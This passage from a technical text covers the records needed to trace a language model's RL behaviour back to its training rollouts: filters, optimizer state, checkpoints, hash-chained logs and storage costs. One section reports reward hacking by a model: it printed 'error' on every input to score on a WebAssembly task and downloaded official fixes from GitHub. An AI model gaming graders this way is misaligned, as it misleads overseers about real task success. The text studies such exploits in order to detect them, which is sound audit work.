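Even for estimating tendencies, the number of useful rollouts matters. Chakma and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt from the initial model and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. Easy prompts had a median of 65 correct responses and slow ones only 8, so the slow prompts' gradients were much noisier. At first, the easy prompts' gradients looked 2.33 times as similar to one another as the slow prompts' did. When every prompt used 11 correct responses, the ratio fell to 1.54. (Only 28 of the 71 slow prompts had that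 many, so the lower figure may not apply to the hardest ones.)

### What rollouts show without gradients

*Avalon-M1* used complete event logs to find reward exploits without computing any influence scores. It reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, though many of these were for crashes and faulty tasks.

Some exploits were visible from the rewards. In one task, the model had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level program format, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score. In those sessions, the model had found that printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest result. To find other exploits, the developers had to read the model's actions. In a set of software-repair tasks, the model had downloaded the repository or the official fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with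 0.05 for the others. For the three best sessions in each environment, the developers also rebuilt the submitted program from its edit history and checked what it did.

Rewards and group memberships then show whether the update encouraged or discouraged each exploit. Suppose 6 rollouts in a group of 16 download the fix and score 0.58, while the other 10 score 0.05. Under GRPO's formula, each of the six gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77. So even without the weights, we can tell that the update encouraged downloading. These records don't show how much of that effect survived to the end of training, or whether the exploit also caused behaviour that looks nothing like it.

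The logs were enough to fix an environment. They would also be a good place to start many investigations into odd behaviour, since reading a few hundred suspicious rollouts is much easier than computing a million gradients.

### Filter decisions lost

If the filter's decisions are lost but the usage record survives, we can still count what trained the model. But we can't tell why a prompt is missing, so we can't predict how the curriculum would have changed.

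A mixed-reward filter like *DAPO*'s is easy to rebuild if the log has the rewards of every group, including the rejected ones. If those rewards are gone, we can estimate a prompt's success rate $p$ from a nearby checkpoint and work out the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts would have passed:

$$P(\text{pass})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts, a prompt that the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of passing the filter, so we can be fairly sure that the filter kept it. At a 2% success rate, the chance is 15%, so a rejection is likely but far from certain.

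Filters with a pass-rate threshold are harder to reproduce, because many prompts may have pass rates close to the threshold. Chakma and colleagues estimated what would happen if the same model were tested twice. Of the prompts that at least one test marks as below their threshold, both tests would mark 63% with 8 rollouts per prompt and 73% with 16. Reaching 90% would take about 242 rollouts per prompt, or nearly 250,000 rollouts for their small prompt set at a single checkpoint. These numbers depend on the model and the prompts, but a quick test afterwards probably won't reproduce a filter's decisions.

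Samplers with a memory need their own records. *Avalon-M1*, for example, draws more often from environments whose average reward has been rising or falling. If $g_i$ is the recent trend in environment $i$'s reward and $\tilde\Delta_i$ is its latest change, in standard deviations, the sampler uses

$$P(i)\propto e^{|g_i|/0.1},\qquad g_i\leftarrow0.993\,g_i+0.007\,\tilde\Delta_i.$$

If leaving out one prompt had raised an environment's average reward at one step by one standard deviation, the trend $g_i$ would have been 0.007 higher. If the trend was already positive, the odds of drawing that environment would have risen by about 7%. At the next step, the change in average reward would have been one standard deviation lower, because it is measured from the higher average, and this would have canceled almost all of the increase. So the immediate effect on the choice of environment lasts about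 one step. We can calculate this only because we have the formula, and for a real prompt we would also need the logged rewards. We would still have to retrain the model to measure the slower effect, which comes through what the model learned from the prompt.

Missing records of filter decisions may not matter much for questions about average performance. Chakma and colleagues trained five models with each of two difficulty rules, one of which removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The models' accuracy differed by less than one point, though the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. A habit that the model learned from a handful of prompts could depend much more on which of those prompts passed the filter.

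### Optimizer state lost

If we have a run's initial weights and every batch, and the trainer is repeatable, we can recover the optimizer's running averages by replaying the updates. This works because the averages usually start at zero. If we can't replay from the beginning, we can approximate the averages by using a checkpoint's weights to compute gradients on the batches just before it.

The number of batches needed depends on Adam's $\beta_2$. At the default of 0.999, an old squared gradient's contribution takes about 4,600 updates to fall to 1% of its original size. *Avalon-M1* used $\beta_2=0.95$, which reduces this to 90 updates. The weights may change little over 90 updates, and if so the approximation should be good. It would be much less reliable at the default setting, because the early gradients come from a rather different model.

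The optimizer state also reflects any gradient clipping, which is separate from PPO's clipping of probability ratios. *Avalon-M1* scales gradients down whenever their length exceeds 1. If a batch's gradient has length 4, it enters the average of gradients at a quarter of its size, and its square enters the average of squared gradients at a sixteenth. The scaling factor can be recomputed from a complete batch, but not if even one rollout is missing. Logging the gradient's length at every update avoids this problem and takes up almost no space.

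If the logs don't include the optimizer state and we can't approximate it, we can still compute attribution scores with the formulas for plain SGD. In tests on language models by Deng and colleagues, this roughly halved the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of removing training data. The scores may still identify groups of influential rollouts, but they are weak evidence about any single rollout.

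### Sparse checkpoints

A few checkpoints are enough to show when a behaviour appeared, because evaluating the target function on each one requires no training data and no approximation. Suppose the log-probability of an odd answer is −9.0 at the start, −8.8 at step 100, −4.1 at step 200 and −3.9 at step 300. Most of the rise, 4.7 out of 5.1, happened between steps 100 and 200. With 1,024 rollouts per step, this cuts the number of rollouts likely to have caused it from 307,200 to 102,400.

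If the run kept its batches and the optimizer state at step 100, we can replay steps 100 to 200 and evaluate the target after every update. Small random rounding differences may not build up much over 100 steps, so we could identify the important steps even if the replayed weights at step 200 don't exactly match the saved ones.

Without the batches, any rise and fall in the log-probability between checkpoints can't be recovered. It could have jumped to −2 at step 150 and dropped back by step 200, and the checkpoints wouldn't show it. If the rollouts and usage counts were saved but training can't be replayed, TracInCP can still roughly estimate how much each rollout contributed.

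### Only the final weights

With only the finished model, we can test what it does and use influence-function methods such as EK-FAC to estimate how sensitive it is to any text we choose. These estimates can suggest which rollouts would strengthen a behaviour, but they can't show whether the run contained them.

Testing the finished model can still correct mistakes in older evaluations. Luan and colleagues found that one evaluation in their first batch had recorded a different version of the game environment from the one it was compared with. They then had the trained models from all ten seeds play 800 games under the same conditions. This gave a fair comparison of how the models play but couldn't restore the missing update counts.

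Retraining several times with the same prompts and settings can show what this kind of training tends to produce, but each run generates new rollouts and doesn't recover the original ones. If the odd behaviour appears in every run, the cause is probably in the prompts, the grader or the starting model. If it appears in one run out of ten, the cause may be a few chance rollouts, and the original model's rollouts are no longer available to check.

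### What an intact log can certify

A log can also be wrong, or someone may have edited it. A hash chain can reveal edits because each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so a changed entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) combines such a chain with replay for small agents that balance a pole or swing a jointed arm. In replay, a program repeats the recorded actions from the recorded starting seeds and checks that the environment gives the same results.

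This is good evidence that the recorded actions led to the recorded outcomes. But Liu warns that it doesn't recover the weights over time, the optimizer state, the gradients or the random-number state, and that it can't establish whether the record keeper was honest. If the logging code leaves out discarded groups before it computes the hashes, the filter's history will be missing even though the chain is intact.

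A file can also be misleading even if it hasn't been altered. All 232 indexed files for the second batch in *LocusRL* matched their hashes. According to the training description, each example's loss was multiplied by its advantage, which could be negative. But in one batch with an advantage of −1.70, the logged loss was +0.25 times the ordinary loss, and all 1,400 logged ratios were between 0.25 and 1.25.

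If the logged loss is the one that updated the weights, training made those actions more likely, although the description implied the opposite, and an attribution method that used the stated advantages would have given those examples the wrong sign. Luan and colleagues could detect the conflict because the run had logged the advantage, the ordinary loss and the final loss separately. But in batches with mixed outcomes the ratio is only an average, so they couldn't work out the multiplier for each example. The safest thing to log is the number that actually multiplied each rollout's gradient.

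### A minimum log and what it costs

Take a run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step and 4,000 tokens per rollout. At four bytes for each token's identifier and four for its sampling log-probability, the rollouts take up

$$1{,}000\times1{,}024\times4{,}000\times8\text{ bytes}\approx33\text{ GB}.$$

One full checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per weight and four for each of the optimizer's two averages, takes up

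$$7\times10^9\times(2+4+4)\text{ bytes}=70\text{ GB}.$$

The complete rollouts take less than half the space of one checkpoint. The table gives a minimum log for this run, assuming 64 bytes per row, three discarded rollouts for every one used, and eight bytes of sampler state for each of 47,000 prompts.

| Record | Size | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| One row per trained rollout: prompt, group, update, policy version, reward, advantage, applied multiplier | 66 MB | Counting uses and rebuilding batches |
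| Tokens, sampling log-probabilities and token masks | 33 GB | Reading the rollouts and computing their gradients |
| One row per discarded rollout | 200 MB | Rebuilding the filter's decisions |
| Sampler state at every step | 380 MB | Predicting changes to the curriculum |
| Learning rate, gradient length and token total for every update | Under 1 MB | Scaling and checking a replay |
| Settings, seeds, code and grader versions | A few MB | Rerunning the trainer and grader |
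| Initial weights and ten full checkpoints | 714 GB | Locating changes, and replaying from the nearest checkpoint |

Everything except the weights and optimizer state takes up about 34 gigabytes, less than 5% of the total, so if disk space is short, it makes sense to drop checkpoints first. A repeatable trainer can in principle recompute the later weights from the initial weights and a complete set of saved batches, but the batches can't be recovered from the checkpoints.

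Some systems need more storage. Agents may produce 100,000 tokens per rollout, which would raise the 33 gigabytes to about 820. Mixture-of-experts models also need a record of which experts handled each token, because the gradient depends on it. *Avalon-M1* records these choices during generation and reuses them in training. For a model that routes each token to 8 experts in each of 40 layers, storing the choices at one byte each would take 320 bytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for this run. That is not negligible, but it is less than the storage needed for 20 full checkpoints.

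Privacy may be a bigger obstacle to keeping complete records than disk space. Prompts may come from users, and an agent's tool outputs can contain personal data or passwords. Deleting a rollout at someone's request prevents an exact replay from that point onwards. If the text is in a separate file from the rows, the developer can delete it and at least keep the counts. In a hash chain, storing a hash of the text instead of the text itself lets the developer delete the text without breaking the chain.

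Rollouts can also be sensitive because leaking them could spoil the tasks for future tests. *Avalon-M1* reports 60 environments in which the model had received some form of the reference answer. Logs from these environments contain those answers, often next to a working exploit.

Most of the engineering work is making the sampler, grader, filter and trainer pass along the same rollout identifier. Slow writes also mustn't hold up the GPUs. *Avalon-M1*, for example, uploads its rollouts in the background. Even Liu's small ledger needed several repairs. An attempt to compress the log made it larger, and a faulty format forced a change in which fields were hashed.

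A developer can test the whole log early by saving full checkpoints before and after one update, recomputing that update from the log alone, and comparing the weights. For the 7-billion-weight model, this takes 140 gigabytes of temporary space. If the weights don't match, the developer still has time to find and add the missing field.
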